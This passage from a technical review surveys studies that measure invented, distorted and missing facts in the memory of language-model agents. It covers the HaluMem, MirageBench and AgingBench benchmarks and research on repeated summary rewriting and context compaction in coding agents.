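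It also helps to store the image with its description. If the vision model calls a blue clock white, a text record contains only the mistake, but the agent or a second model can look at a stored image again. Claude did this when a saved screenshot helped it realise that it had mistaken a Pokémon Center for a shop.

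## Hallucination measured in conversational agent memory

Almost all the results so far are task scores, which measure whether an agent completed a task, such as putting a mug in a coffee machine, but not how often its summary contained something it had never observed. Researchers have counted such errors directly in the memory systems of chat assistants. These systems use a language model to pick out facts about a user from each conversation, store them as short text entries and give the assistant the relevant ones later. The entries do much the same job as a running summary, because the assistant works from them instead of rereading the old conversations.

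### One wrong answer, several possible causes

Suppose Barbara tells her assistant that she is now a Senior Researcher. Weeks later she asks it for her job title, and it answers "Lead Research Scientist". The memory system may have invented that title when it first wrote an entry about her job, or it may have stored the right title and changed it to the wrong one in a later update. The system's search may also have missed the right entry, or the model may have received that entry and misread it.

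The job titles come from an example by Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, who describe the process as a chain:

memory = update(extract(dialogue))

answer = model(retrieve(memory, question), question)

A test that scores only the final answer measures all the steps together, so it can't show which one failed. A correct answer also doesn't show that the memory is free of invented facts. If the system has recorded a dog that Barbara doesn't have, the test will miss the error unless a question asks about her pets.

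### Conversations with a known correct memory

HaluMem, the benchmark on which Yang and colleagues tested ProMem's entailment check, examines the stages separately. It first appeared in November 2025, and a revised version followed in January 2026. To grade a memory after every session, the researchers had to know what it should contain, so they created the facts first and the conversations afterwards:

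1. They generated 20 fictional users, each with a stable background, current circumstances such as job and health, and six to eight preferences.
2. They planned how each user's life would change over the years, mainly through career events.
3. They turned the plan into a sequence of events.
4. For each event, they produced a summary of a conversation and a list of memory points, which are the facts a good system should store. If a memory point replaces an earlier one, it keeps the old version too.
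5. They expanded the summaries into full conversations and added distractors, which are false but plausible memories that the assistant mentions and the user doesn't confirm.
6. They wrote questions and linked each answer to the memory points that support it.

Language models wrote most of HaluMem, which contains 14,948 memory points and 3,467 questions, with 3,122 required updates and 2,648 distractors. In HaluMem-Medium, each user's conversations total about 160,000 tokens. HaluMem-Long pads them to a million tokens with unrelated exchanges about mathematics and general knowledge. Eight annotators checked 700 sessions, about half of the Medium set, and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

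The extraction test compares the entries a system writes after each session with the reference memory points. Recall is the share of memory points the system captured. Accuracy is the average score of all the entries it wrote. An entry gets full marks if everything in it is supported, half marks if only part of it is, and zero otherwise. The test also measures the share of distractors the system ignored. GPT-4o does the grading.

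### Counting wrong and missing updates

The update test looks only at memory points that should have changed, and uses three formulas:

update accuracy = correct updates / required updates

update hallucination rate = wrong updates / required updates

update omission rate = missed updates / required updates

Suppose the conversations require 100 updates. A system makes 25 correctly, gets 1 wrong and misses 74, so its accuracy is 25%, its hallucination rate 1% and its omission rate 74%. The hallucination rate is low partly because the system wrote only 26 updates, and about 4% of those were wrong. Another system might make 87 updates correctly, get 3 wrong and miss 10. Its hallucination rate is three times as high, at 3%, although a slightly smaller share of its written updates is wrong (3 of 90, or 3.3%).

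It therefore helps to calculate a fourth figure, wrong / (correct + wrong), which a system can't improve just by making fewer updates.

A missed update can leave an outdated statement in memory. If Barbara's health has worsened from good to poor and the system misses the change, the assistant may tell her that she is in good health. Chen and colleagues also count an update as missed if the system writes a new entry but leaves out something important.

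### Results for six memory systems

This table covers the extraction test. The arrows run from HaluMem-Medium to HaluMem-Long.

| System | Entries written | Memory points captured (%) | Accuracy of entries (%) | Distractors ignored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 16,291 → 2,433 | 42.9 → 3.2 | 60.9 → 46.0 | 56.8 → 87.7 |
| Mem0-Graph | 16,230 → 1,866 | 43.3 → 2.2 | 61.9 → 41.3 | 55.7 → 88.4 |
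| Memobase | 17,081 → 11,795 | 14.6 → 6.2 | 32.3 → 25.6 | 80.8 → 85.4 |
| MemOS | 71,793 → 99,462 | 74.1 → 81.9 | 59.6 → 43.8 | 44.9 → 28.9 |
| Supermemory | 22,551 → 77,134 | 41.5 → 53.0 | 60.8 → 29.7 | 51.8 → 36.9 |

The sixth system, Zep, has no function for listing the entries from one session, so the researchers could test it only on updates and answers.

MemOS captured by far the most memory points, but it also stored more than half of the distractors. Memobase ignored most distractors but also missed most real memories. A system that stored nothing would ignore every distractor, so the distractor score means little without recall.

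The next table has the other two tests on HaluMem-Medium. "Wrong" and "missing" are the hallucination and omission rates.

| System | Updates correct (%) | Updates wrong (%) | Updates missing (%) | Answers correct (%) | Answers wrong (%) | Answers missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 25.5 | 0.45 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
| Mem0-Graph | 24.5 | 0.26 | 75.2 | 54.7 | 19.3 | 26.1 |
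| Memobase | 5.2 | 0.55 | 94.3 | 35.3 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| MemOS | 62.1 | 0.42 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| Supermemory | 16.4 | 1.15 | 82.5 | 54.1 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
| Zep | 47.3 | 0.42 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 | 22.6 |

On HaluMem-Long, the scores of MemOS and Supermemory changed little. Zep's scores fell, to 37% of the required updates made and 50% of the questions answered correctly. The two Mem0 versions made only 1.5% of the updates and answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

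### Invention or omission?

For updates, omission is the larger problem. Even MemOS missed 37% of them, while no system got more than about 1% of them wrong. Chen and colleagues warn that the low hallucination rates may only reflect how few updates the systems attempted, since a system that never stored the old fact usually can't update it. The fourth figure supports this for Memobase and Supermemory, which got 9.6% and 6.6% of the updates they made wrong, compared with less than 2% for the other four systems.

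Some updates counted as omissions may have been in the system's memory. To check an update, the researchers retrieved the ten most relevant entries from memory and graded those. If the new entry existed but the search didn't return it, the update counted as an omission.

For answers, omission is still ahead, but only slightly for most systems.

Unsupported content is at least as serious a problem as omission when memories are written. Partly supported entries get half marks, so MemOS's accuracy of 59.6% means that at least 40% of its entries, or about 29,000, contained something unsupported. It missed fewer than 4,000 memory points. The true number of inventions may be lower, because GPT-4o had only the current dialogue and its reference points as evidence and may have marked down entries that correctly drew on an earlier session. It may also have passed some false entries, because any false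 remarks by the assistant were part of that evidence.

*EvalMem* (2026) separates out the retrieval stage, which HaluMem doesn't score. It ran seven memory systems with GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a set of 1,986 questions about long conversations. For each question, model-based checks look for the needed fact in the system's store, examine what its search returned, and test whether the model can answer from clean evidence. On average, 22.1% of questions had a wrong answer linked to retrieval, 7.7% to storage and 6.5% to answering. These percentages can overlap because one wrong answer can have several causes.

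The storage errors were missing facts (3.8% of questions), wrong values (1.3%), ambiguous entries (1.8%) and invented facts (0.8%). However, the checks covered missing facts only in the 1,540 questions that have an answer, and invented facts only in the 446 that don't. Of the questions where each could occur, missing facts affected 4.9% and invented facts 3.6%, so these rates are much closer than the shares of all questions.

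The main cause of memory errors depends on the system and the questions used to test it. In *LazyMem* (2026), three experts traced each of a memory system's errors to the first stage that failed. With a 4-billion-parameter model, compressing the evidence caused 13 of 15 errors on one benchmark but only 12 of 60 on LoCoMo.

When a question depends on a memory, distorting that memory does almost as much harm as removing it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) gave three models the same context with the relevant memory correct, distorted or removed. Distorting it raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing it by 93 to nearly 100. One natural distortion turned a user's plan to build an academy into the statement that she was already building it. ABBEL's rule against mentioning future actions guards against the same confusion.

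### Guesses about users

Some invented entries start as guesses about what a person is probably like. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) calls this over-inference and measures it with a benchmark, MirageBench. MirageBench has 150 fictional users with 15 attributes each, but the model is given only three facts about each user. For instance, one user is a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. The model then does six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a letter of recommendation or describing the user's home.

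Claude Opus 4.7 acted as judge. It split each reply into claims and sorted them into four classes:

| Class | Example claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The user enjoys rock climbing. | The user described an amazing climbing trip. |
| Reasonable | The user might be a night owl. | The user was still watching anime at 4 a.m. |
| Stereotype | The apartment has a modern, functional design. | The user is a software engineer. |
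| Fabricated | The user wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure. | None |

The over-inference rate is the share of claims in the last two classes. As with invented facts, a guess counts even if it matches the user's hidden profile. But the "reasonable" class includes small inferences that STEP-HRL's rules would forbid.

After writing each reply, the model under test also sorted its own claims into the same classes. These are the results for all 12 models, based on 143,616 claims:

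| Model | Over-inference according to the judge (%) | Over-inference according to the model itself (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 45.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 44.6 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 44.5 | 45.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 43.1 | 58.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.2 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.6 | 49.0 |
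| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.1 | 43.2 |

These rates are high partly because the tasks call for guesses. Sun and colleagues prompted the models to be "specific and personalized", and the task "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like" had an over-inference rate of 58%, compared with 27% for the birthday gift task. When they instead asked the models to list inferences from the three facts and justify them, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect.

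The benchmark also scores replies, not stored memories. If a user asks for a guess at what someone's apartment looks like, an imaginary sofa in the reply does little harm. But if the system later saves the sofa to memory without marking it as a guess, it becomes an invented fact. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored entry as stated, inferred or generated without evidence, which is similar to separating "Observed" from "Guess" in a running summary.

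#### Can models report their own over-inference?

The judge tended to find more over-inference in models that reported less of it themselves. The rank correlation was −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Sun and colleagues suggest that models differ in how strictly they label their own claims. Qwen3-8B, for example, labeled nearly all of its guesses as reasonable.

This finding is uncertain because it is based on only 12 models. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.90 to +0.06, which includes zero. The result also depends heavily on the two most lenient models. Without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the correlation in the table weakens to −0.33, which could easily be chance among ten models. The safe conclusion is that a low self-reported rate is not evidence that one model is more careful than another.

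Self-reports are more useful for comparing replies from the same model. When one reply had a lot of over-inference and another had less, the model's own audit ranked them correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer could use these audits to decide which entries to check first.

#### The two-user pilot

In a separate pilot, Sun and colleagues had the models maintain a user profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, and the model removed only 0.4% of them per round. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. GPT-5.4-nano stayed at about 15 attributes but replaced most of them each round.

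The pilot used only two fictional users. Its prompt told the models not to remove an entry unless a new message directly contradicted it, so the memory was almost certain to grow. The researchers counted the attributes but did not grade how many were unsupported. The pilot does show that models following the same instruction can treat old guesses very differently. Longer tests are needed to find out whether memory gets worse over many more updates.

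### Errors with the answer in view

Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya (2026), in *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, sort wrong answers into four types: commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. An omission is an honest failure, in which the model's answer is that it couldn't find the information. Confabulation can occur even when the correct answer is in the text the model has just received. In their usual senses, commission would mean adding something false and distortion would mean changing something true.

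The researchers tested Qwen3-32B with a memory system that retrieves past conversations. They used the 500 questions of LongMemEval, a benchmark by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) that covers finding facts, combining information across sessions, reasoning about time, following updates and declining to answer. Three annotators labelled every question and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The study's abstract doesn't report how common each of the four types was, so we can't tell from it whether confabulation or omission occurred more often.

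Overall accuracy in the drift study was only 24.9%. The same model, Qwen3-32B, answered 76.4% of LongMemEval questions correctly with the memory system in *Chain-of-Memory* (2026), and 81.8% when given only the relevant evidence. Most of the errors in the drift study therefore probably came from its memory setup, and a better system would likely produce a different mix of errors.

The finding about confabulation is more likely to hold elsewhere. Even when given only the relevant evidence, the same model got 18% of the questions wrong, although some of those were probably reasoning errors. Better retrieval can fix omissions but not these errors, because the model already had the evidence it needed.

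When a more accurate system fails, it may also be less likely to refuse to answer. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), specific wrong answers made up 93.9% of the errors of the most accurate memory system and 62.7% of the errors of the least accurate. The rest were refusals. Users can supply the missing fact after a refusal, but they may not notice that a confident answer is wrong.

### How far to trust these measurements

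All the large counts depend on a language model as judge. Sun and colleagues compared their judge with one human annotator on 400 claims, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. In HaluMem, annotators checked the conversations, memory points and questions, but not GPT-4o's grades. GPT-4o also refined the fictional users and wrote the answers that it later graded.

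*We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found that the benchmark's model judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers and that 6.4% of the answer key was wrong. HaluMem's annotators rejected about 4% of its items, so a difference between update hallucination rates of 0.3% and 0.5% is too small to mean anything. The omission rates are so much larger that errors on this scale wouldn't change the main result.

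The conversations are artificial too. HaluMem's users reveal details of their lives in a planned order, and their assistants deliberately bring up false memories. A real assistant may bring up false memories more or less often, and a real user may object to them. The results are therefore better evidence of which errors a system can make than of how often its users will encounter them.

There is also a conflict of interest. Seven of HaluMem's nine authors also co-wrote the MemOS paper, and MemOS leads the table. The first version of *HaluMem* (2025) didn't include MemOS, and the best results were below 50% for updates and 56% for answers. However, the new table also shows that MemOS stored more distractors than any other system. *EvalMem*, from a different team, ranked MemOS fourth of seven on LoCoMo, but it tested none of the other systems in HaluMem, so its results can't be used to check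 the ranking. Newer systems may have overtaken all of them. Wizwand's *memory extraction* page, which tracks benchmark results, lists MemReader-0.6B with a memory accuracy of 95.66 on HaluMem.

Invented facts are easier to check in household tasks than in conversation. If a summary states that fridge 1 is empty, the agent can open the fridge, and in a simulator that observation is conclusive. An assistant that has stored the wrong job title can only ask the person concerned, who may be joking or out of date. In a simulator, a program can also replace the model that judges the memory, and sometimes the model that writes it. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit (2026) had a program extract the signs of failure from ALFWorld runs instead of letting the agent diagnose itself, and mentions of the correct object rose from 0% to 86%.

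HaluMem's update formulas would need one change to work on running summaries. The update hallucination rate covers only required updates, so it misses effects that the model infers but never observes. For example, when the agent tries to clean tomato 1 and sees "Nothing happens", the tomato's state requires no update. If the summary then describes the tomato as clean, the rate stays at zero. Dividing the unsupported changes by all the changes the model made would count this error.

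## What repeated rewriting does to agent memory

The memory systems in HaluMem store facts as separate entries, so an update usually changes only a few of them. An agent with a running summary rewrites the whole text at each update, and any rewrite can drop or alter a fact. Most research on repeated rewriting concerns a different kind of memory, the lessons an agent keeps from one task to the next.

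A running summary describes one task, as in "Countertop 1 searched, no mug". Consolidation rewrites many past records into a few lessons, which are claims about many tasks, such as "mugs are often in cabinets". A lesson has to go beyond what the agent observed, so it can't meet the standard of support that applies to a running summary.

The model still updates both kinds of memory in the same way, usually without the earlier evidence in its context, so results about the update step should also apply to running summaries. Results about generalising badly from one kind of task to another apply less well, because a running summary covers only one task.

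### The same experience, consolidated once or in a stream

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models the same records of past tasks in two ways. The model either read all the records and wrote its lessons once, or received a few records at a time and updated its lessons after each batch. Since the records were the same, any difference in later performance has to come from how the model updated its memory.

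Their clearest test used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the model sees pairs of coloured grids and writes a program that turns each input into its output. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 test puzzles without any memory. The researchers then showed it the same puzzles one at a time, with correct solutions, and had it update its lessons after each one. After ten passes through the set, GPT-5.4 solved only about 54% of the puzzles using its lessons. The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results in the paper's body support a failure rate of about 46%. When the model consolidated all 19 puzzles into lessons at once, it still solved all or nearly all of them.

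In ALFWorld, streaming scored 17 to 38 points lower than one pass. Other tests followed a single memory as it grew. In ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then fell until the test ended at 100 updates, in some cases to below the score without memory. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent scored 0.64 with lessons from 8 past runs but 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same as with no lessons. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday phone apps, seven published memory systems all ended 4 to 50 points below their best scores.

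In one ALFWorld run, repeated updates removed most of the benefit of a good memory. GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons from 768 successful runs, and with them Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 test tasks. After GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, updated the lessons 200 times, Qwen3.5-27B completed 22, compared with 19 without any memory. This is an extreme case because GPT-5 nano is a weak model, but developers often give memory updates to a cheaper model.

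### What the repeats show

The fall from 100% to 54% overstates the damage. The researchers had picked puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved, and because the model samples its answers, it would fail some of them on another attempt even if nothing else changed. When they repeated the experiment ten times, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.0% with one-pass lessons and 55.8% with streamed ones. That 14-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but it is much smaller than the original 46-point drop.

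They also ran a larger test on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least half the time without memory:

| Memory | Average accuracy (%) | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 33 |
| Lessons after one pass through the stream | 55.1 | 22 |
| Lessons after ten passes | 38.5 | 20 |

After one pass, the average had hardly changed, but GPT-5.4 never solved 11 of the puzzles. A model with a 50% chance of solving a puzzle would fail ten times in a row only about 0.1% of the time. The lessons must therefore have made some puzzles reliably harder and others easier, as we would expect if they contained rules that were wrong for those 11.

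Newer agents have the same problem when they manage their own memory. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control over their notes in a coding agent called OpenCode, and tested them on 50 puzzles as the notes grew:

| Model | No memory (%) | Best score (%) | After 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

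Some decline from the best score is expected, because the best of several noisy measurements is usually a lucky one. GPT-5.5's fall from 80% to 68% is a difference of only six puzzles. Comparing the final score with the score without memory is fairer. By that measure, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek lost 10 points, GLM's score was unchanged and Sonnet 5 gained 8. On average, these agents did no better after 400 steps of note-taking than they did without memory. Stronger models have come out since, and they may do better.

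### Three causes, and which of them produce false statements

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes: wrong grouping, lost conditions and overfitting. They describe the result as distortion rather than loss, in which the memory fills up with "assertions that were never true". Their examples only partly support this, because some of the worst failures came from omissions.

**Wrong grouping** means that the model treats tasks with different rules as one kind, which can lead it to invent rules. In some puzzles, the rule was to keep only the objects inside a frame. In its lesson for these puzzles, GPT-5.4 added a step: find an object of the same shape outside the frame and mark the inner object's centre with the outer object's colour. No puzzle in the set had that rule. The model had combined parts of three real rules, much as an agent might merge two bowls into one in its summary.

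**Lost conditions** are omissions that turn true statements into false ones. After the 200 updates in ALFWorld, 21 of the 38 lessons began with some version of "always illuminate targets with the desklamp". This is good advice for the 8 of 48 test tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp, but it wastes time in the other 40. A running summary can go wrong in the same way, for example if a rewrite drops the words "when last measured" from a temperature reading.

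**Overfitting** happens when the model sees many similar tasks and writes a lesson that fits only those. One ALFWorld lesson told the agent to put a heated mug straight into the cabinet, although other tasks of this type have other destinations. Such a lesson can be true of every run it was based on and still be false as a general rule. This should be less of a problem for running summaries, since they don't have to apply to new tasks.

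Some lessons became vague without becoming false. GPT-5 mini rewrote its lesson about a single puzzle 50 times. The puzzle's rule was to recolour the largest object. The first version of the lesson mentioned "max size", but the last referred only to a "derived per-object numeric attribute", which doesn't specify what to measure.

Omitting lessons from memory can also cause failures, even when the lessons that remain are accurate. After ten passes through the 19 puzzles, one memory contained a single lesson, which was correct for puzzles about objects inside frames. GPT-5.4 applied it to a new puzzle that only required erasing everything of one colour, and produced an empty grid. It failed all ten tests with this memory and passed all ten without it.

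Failed attempts were another source of invented facts. In a run where GPT-5.4 could learn from its failures as well as its successes, two of its final five lessons described a nonexistent rule for shifting the strokes of "glyph-like" objects. The researchers traced this rule to a line of code that kept appearing in failed programs and erased the leftmost cell of a row, a repeated mistake that the model had apparently taken for a pattern.

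Only one of the tests comes close to counting errors. In ScienceWorld, a language model judged the lessons in two memories, one that accumulated over 15 tasks and one that started afresh for each task. The accumulating memory gained overgeneralised lessons about five times as fast as the other, and "garbage" lessons about 20 times as fast. These labels don't separate false lessons from useless ones, so the study doesn't show how much of the damage came from invention.

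### Editing old text and building on it

To find out which part of the update does the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its lessons after each of 400 solved puzzles:

| What the model could do | Accuracy on new puzzles (%) |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and edit lessons | 43.2 |
| Add lessons only | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0 |
| Add lessons only, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0 |
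| Keep the solved puzzles and write no lessons | 76.6 |

Without memory, the model scored 38.6%. Preventing the model from editing lessons, while still letting it delete them, raised the score by 21 points. Hiding the earlier lessons from a model that could only add new ones raised it by 20. In these figures, editing old lessons and building on them look about equally harmful, although Zhang and colleagues call editing the most damaging step. They give no error ranges for the restricted versions, and hiding the earlier lessons stopped helping when the model received eight puzzles per update instead of one.

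STEP-HRL's local-progress policy does both of the harmful things, while PABU's list of attempted commands avoids the editing because a program maintains it.

The length of the memory does not explain the decline. When the researchers padded the prompt with unrelated puzzles to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than 4 points. An automatic search for a better prompt raised the score with badly degraded lessons from 48% to 66%, but didn't solve the problem. The winning prompt instructed the model to treat the lessons as "a tentative hint, not a correct rule". Qingze gave the Pokémon player a similar warning.

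### Keeping the records instead

If consolidation loses so much, an obvious alternative is to show the model its past runs and skip the lessons. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in ALFWorld, averaging over four repeats:

| Memory | GPT-5.4 mini (%) | GPT-5 mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| Records of past runs | 91.1 | 81.9 |
| Lessons from ACE | 75.3 | 60.4 |
| Lessons from Agent Workflow Memory | 69.1 | 46.4 |
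| Lessons from Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1 | 48.2 |

The records did far better than any of the three consolidation methods. The results were closer in AppWorld, where a version of ACE beat the records by three or four tasks in 100 for two of the four models.

In ALFWorld and AppWorld, a model had already condensed each run once to produce the records that the paper calls raw, and in ALFWorld it had also added its own guidelines. These tests therefore compare summarising each run once with repeatedly rewriting a shared text. A single careful summary of a run was clearly useful. The model received the actual solutions only in the ARC-AGI tests, where it scored 76.6% with the program code and 70.4% with descriptions in words.

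Agents also seemed to prefer records to lessons when given the choice. In another ARC-AGI test, the agent could keep a solved puzzle, delete it or consolidate it. It soon filled the space for records and wrote few lessons. It did about as well when the researchers switched consolidation off.

Zhang and colleagues don't regard this as a permanent solution. They expect that agents will eventually need abstraction, because records grow without bound and it is hard to combine what is useful in hundreds of them. They recommend keeping the records as evidence and consolidating only occasionally. A single household task is much easier to handle, because its record ends after 50 steps at most and the program can keep all of it.

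### AgingBench: four kinds of decline

AgingBench, also from May 2026 and later revised, tests memory that is closer to a running summary, because it consists of facts and not lessons. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, planted facts in artificial conversations between a user and an assistant over 50 to 200 sessions. At set points they asked about those facts, and a program checked the answers. They distinguish four kinds of decline:

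- **Compression:** the memory no longer contains the fact.
- **Interference:** the memory still contains the fact, but similar facts about other people get in the way.
- **Revision:** a value has changed, and the assistant gives an outdated one.
- **Maintenance:** the memory loses facts because of an operation on the system, such as replacing the model that writes it.

To find out where errors arise, the researchers replace parts of the system with perfect versions. They first test the assistant as it is. Then they replace its search with one that returns every stored entry containing the right value or a competing one. Finally, they bypass the memory and supply the original passages. Suppose accuracy is 60% in the first test, 75% in the second and 95% in the third. Searching then accounts for 15 points of error, writing to memory for 20, and using the evidence for the last 5. A summary that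 is always in the prompt needs no search, so the researchers check whether it contains the right value.

In one example, the user's budget app worked with ZephyrBank and another person's app worked with StarlingBank. When asked about the user's app, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. Three of the six had stored the information they needed and answered correctly when given a perfect search. The other three answered correctly only when given the original passages. Two of those three rewrote their summaries as they went, and both had dropped ZephyrBank, so an omission in memory led to a false answer.

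#### Lost and outdated facts

This table shows the share of planted facts missing from memory after 50 sessions:

| Memory | GPT-4o mini (%) | GPT-6 Luna (%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (%) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary rewritten after each session | 88 | 56 | 22 | 60 |
| Latest session word for word, summary of the rest | 88 | 97 | 30 | 88 |
| Separate notes that the model edits | 76 | 9 | 17 | 1 |
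| Raw conversations with a search tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rewritten summaries lost the most facts, even with recent models, but the same models lost few when they kept separate notes. Part of the difference comes from the test's word limit, which applied to the summaries but not to the notes. A summary could have only about 2% as many words as the conversations it covered, and if it was still too long after a second attempt, the software cut off the end. In one run, the user's favourite skincare brand moved towards the end of a growing summary and disappeared between sessions 30 and 35, when the software was cutting 159 to 630 words each time.

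Accuracy on the planted facts still fell by 29 to 37 points when the assistant kept the raw conversations, because the search increasingly returned other people's values. When a fact had changed, this assistant gave an outdated value 54% to 69% of the time, compared with 13% to 56% for an assistant using the rewritten summary. Some of the summary's advantage comes from omission, since an assistant can't give an outdated value if its summary has lost the fact altogether.

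Replacing the model can also damage a memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept most facts when it summarized older sessions. When the newer Haiku 5.5 took over at session 30, the memory lost a further 64% of the facts it had originally stored.

AgingBench does not count invented facts. Its compression test only checks whether the right value appears somewhere in the memory, so a summary could contain any number of invented facts and still get a perfect score. The test can also miss distortions. One user was loyal to the skincare brand VelvetEssence, but GPT-4o mini recorded it as the user's preferred store. The name was still in memory, so the test counted the fact as kept, but from session 12 the assistant gave the neighbour's brand instead. A single later update deleted 86 notes and left five, none of which mentioned VelvetEssence.

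#### Values that have to be recomputed

Some answers depend on a whole series of updates, such as how many times a value has changed. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna the complete history of 200 sessions and asked three questions about each changing value:

| Number of versions | Current value correct (%) | Previous value correct (%) | Count of versions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
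| 10 | 97 | 89 | 61 |
| 20 | 94 | 78 | 17 |
| 30 | 83 | 64 | 6 |

Nothing had been rewritten here, so the model made these errors in reading. It could usually find the latest value in a long history but could rarely count 20 changes spread across it. Each figure comes from only about 36 questions, but the fall in the last column is far too large to be chance. An assistant that searched the raw conversations did even worse and got no counts right at 20 versions.

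A raw record therefore doesn't cover everything a household agent needs to know. The record contains each delivery of a mug, but the agent may still miscount the deliveries. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing values like this count in a structured form and updating them as changes happen. For ALFWorld, a program like that of Kumar and colleagues could keep a counter.

### Compaction in coding agents

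Coding agents are the most widely used programs that work from summaries of their own history. When the history gets too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Long jobs require many compactions. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and several other agents build each new summary on the previous one.

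Most tests of compaction measure what it leaves out. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) counts how many facts a model can still recall from a compacted text. Its example is a summary that correctly describes a drug as working against several related enzymes but omits the exact measurements for each.

In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) forced 108 compactions of one Claude Haiku 4.5 coding session. At the start, the agent saw ten made-up facts, such as a code for a build freeze, in a file that was then deleted. All ten were missing from the first summary and from 106 of the 108 summaries overall, so the first compaction caused nearly all the loss. The facts were unrelated to the agent's main work, so dropping them was not unreasonable. When a separate program stored the same facts and inserted them after each compaction, they arrived intact every time. Saha also found that invented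 claims about the state of the task carried over from earlier summaries to later ones.

#### Unsupported statements per round

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) comes closest to counting the invented facts in each round of rewriting. Min and Chen collected 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with the compaction prompt of an agent called OpenClaw while working on AppWorld tasks. A model called Jev judged whether each entry had a source in the environment's outputs or in the previous summary.

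| Part of the summary | Entries | Unsupported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4 |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1 |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0 |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7 |
| Pending requests from the user | 1,384 | 86.1 |

The average number of unsupported entries among a summary's decisions and to-dos did not grow with repeated compaction. It was 4.3 in the first compaction, 3.9 in the second and 3.8 in later ones. Only 20.5% of these entries reappeared in the next summary, but the model wrote new ones every time. In terms of the toy model of accumulation, both the rate of new errors and the rate of removal were high. A few entries lasted much longer than the rest. If every entry had the same 20.5% chance of surviving each round, fewer than 1% would last three rounds, but 5.3% did.

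These figures don't measure how often facts are invented. Many of the entries are plans, and an entry that only repeats the user's instructions counts as unsupported because Min and Chen don't treat the task text as a source. Jev is also strict, and in a check against labelled entries it recognised only 64% of the supported ones. Most unsupported entries were correct (90.6%, against 92.2% of supported ones). But an invention copied from the previous summary can pass as supported. With about four unsupported entries per summary and a fifth of them copied, this could hide roughly one per round.

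Unsupported entries caused some failures. Min and Chen used language models to analyse 35 failed runs and found that in 29 of them, the agent's mistake came from acting on a specific entry in its summary. No output supported 22 of these entries, and 3 entries contradicted an output. In one task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to leave meditation out, so the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to no. The analysis covers only failures, so it can't show how often an unsupported entry does harm. Most unsupported entries were probably harmless, since the 270 runs contained thousands of them and only 44 runs failed.

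After each compaction, Min and Chen then had a program delete every entry that Jev judged unsupported. With GPT-5.6 Luna, success on new AppWorld tasks rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, close to the 84.1% the agent reached with its full history. The gains were smaller with another model and on office tasks, and average success fell by a point in one of the four combinations of model and task set. But the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose in every combination, by 2 to 9 points.

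This result is better than Chu's, where replacing unsupported restrictions with filler barely changed what the agents did. Min and Chen's agents may have done better because they could still read the original instruction, so deleting a bad paraphrase left them with the correct version. But deletion can also remove something the agent needs. In one AppWorld task, the program deleted a correct note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna worked this out again from the instruction, but the other model, MiniMax-M3, did not and failed two of its three runs.
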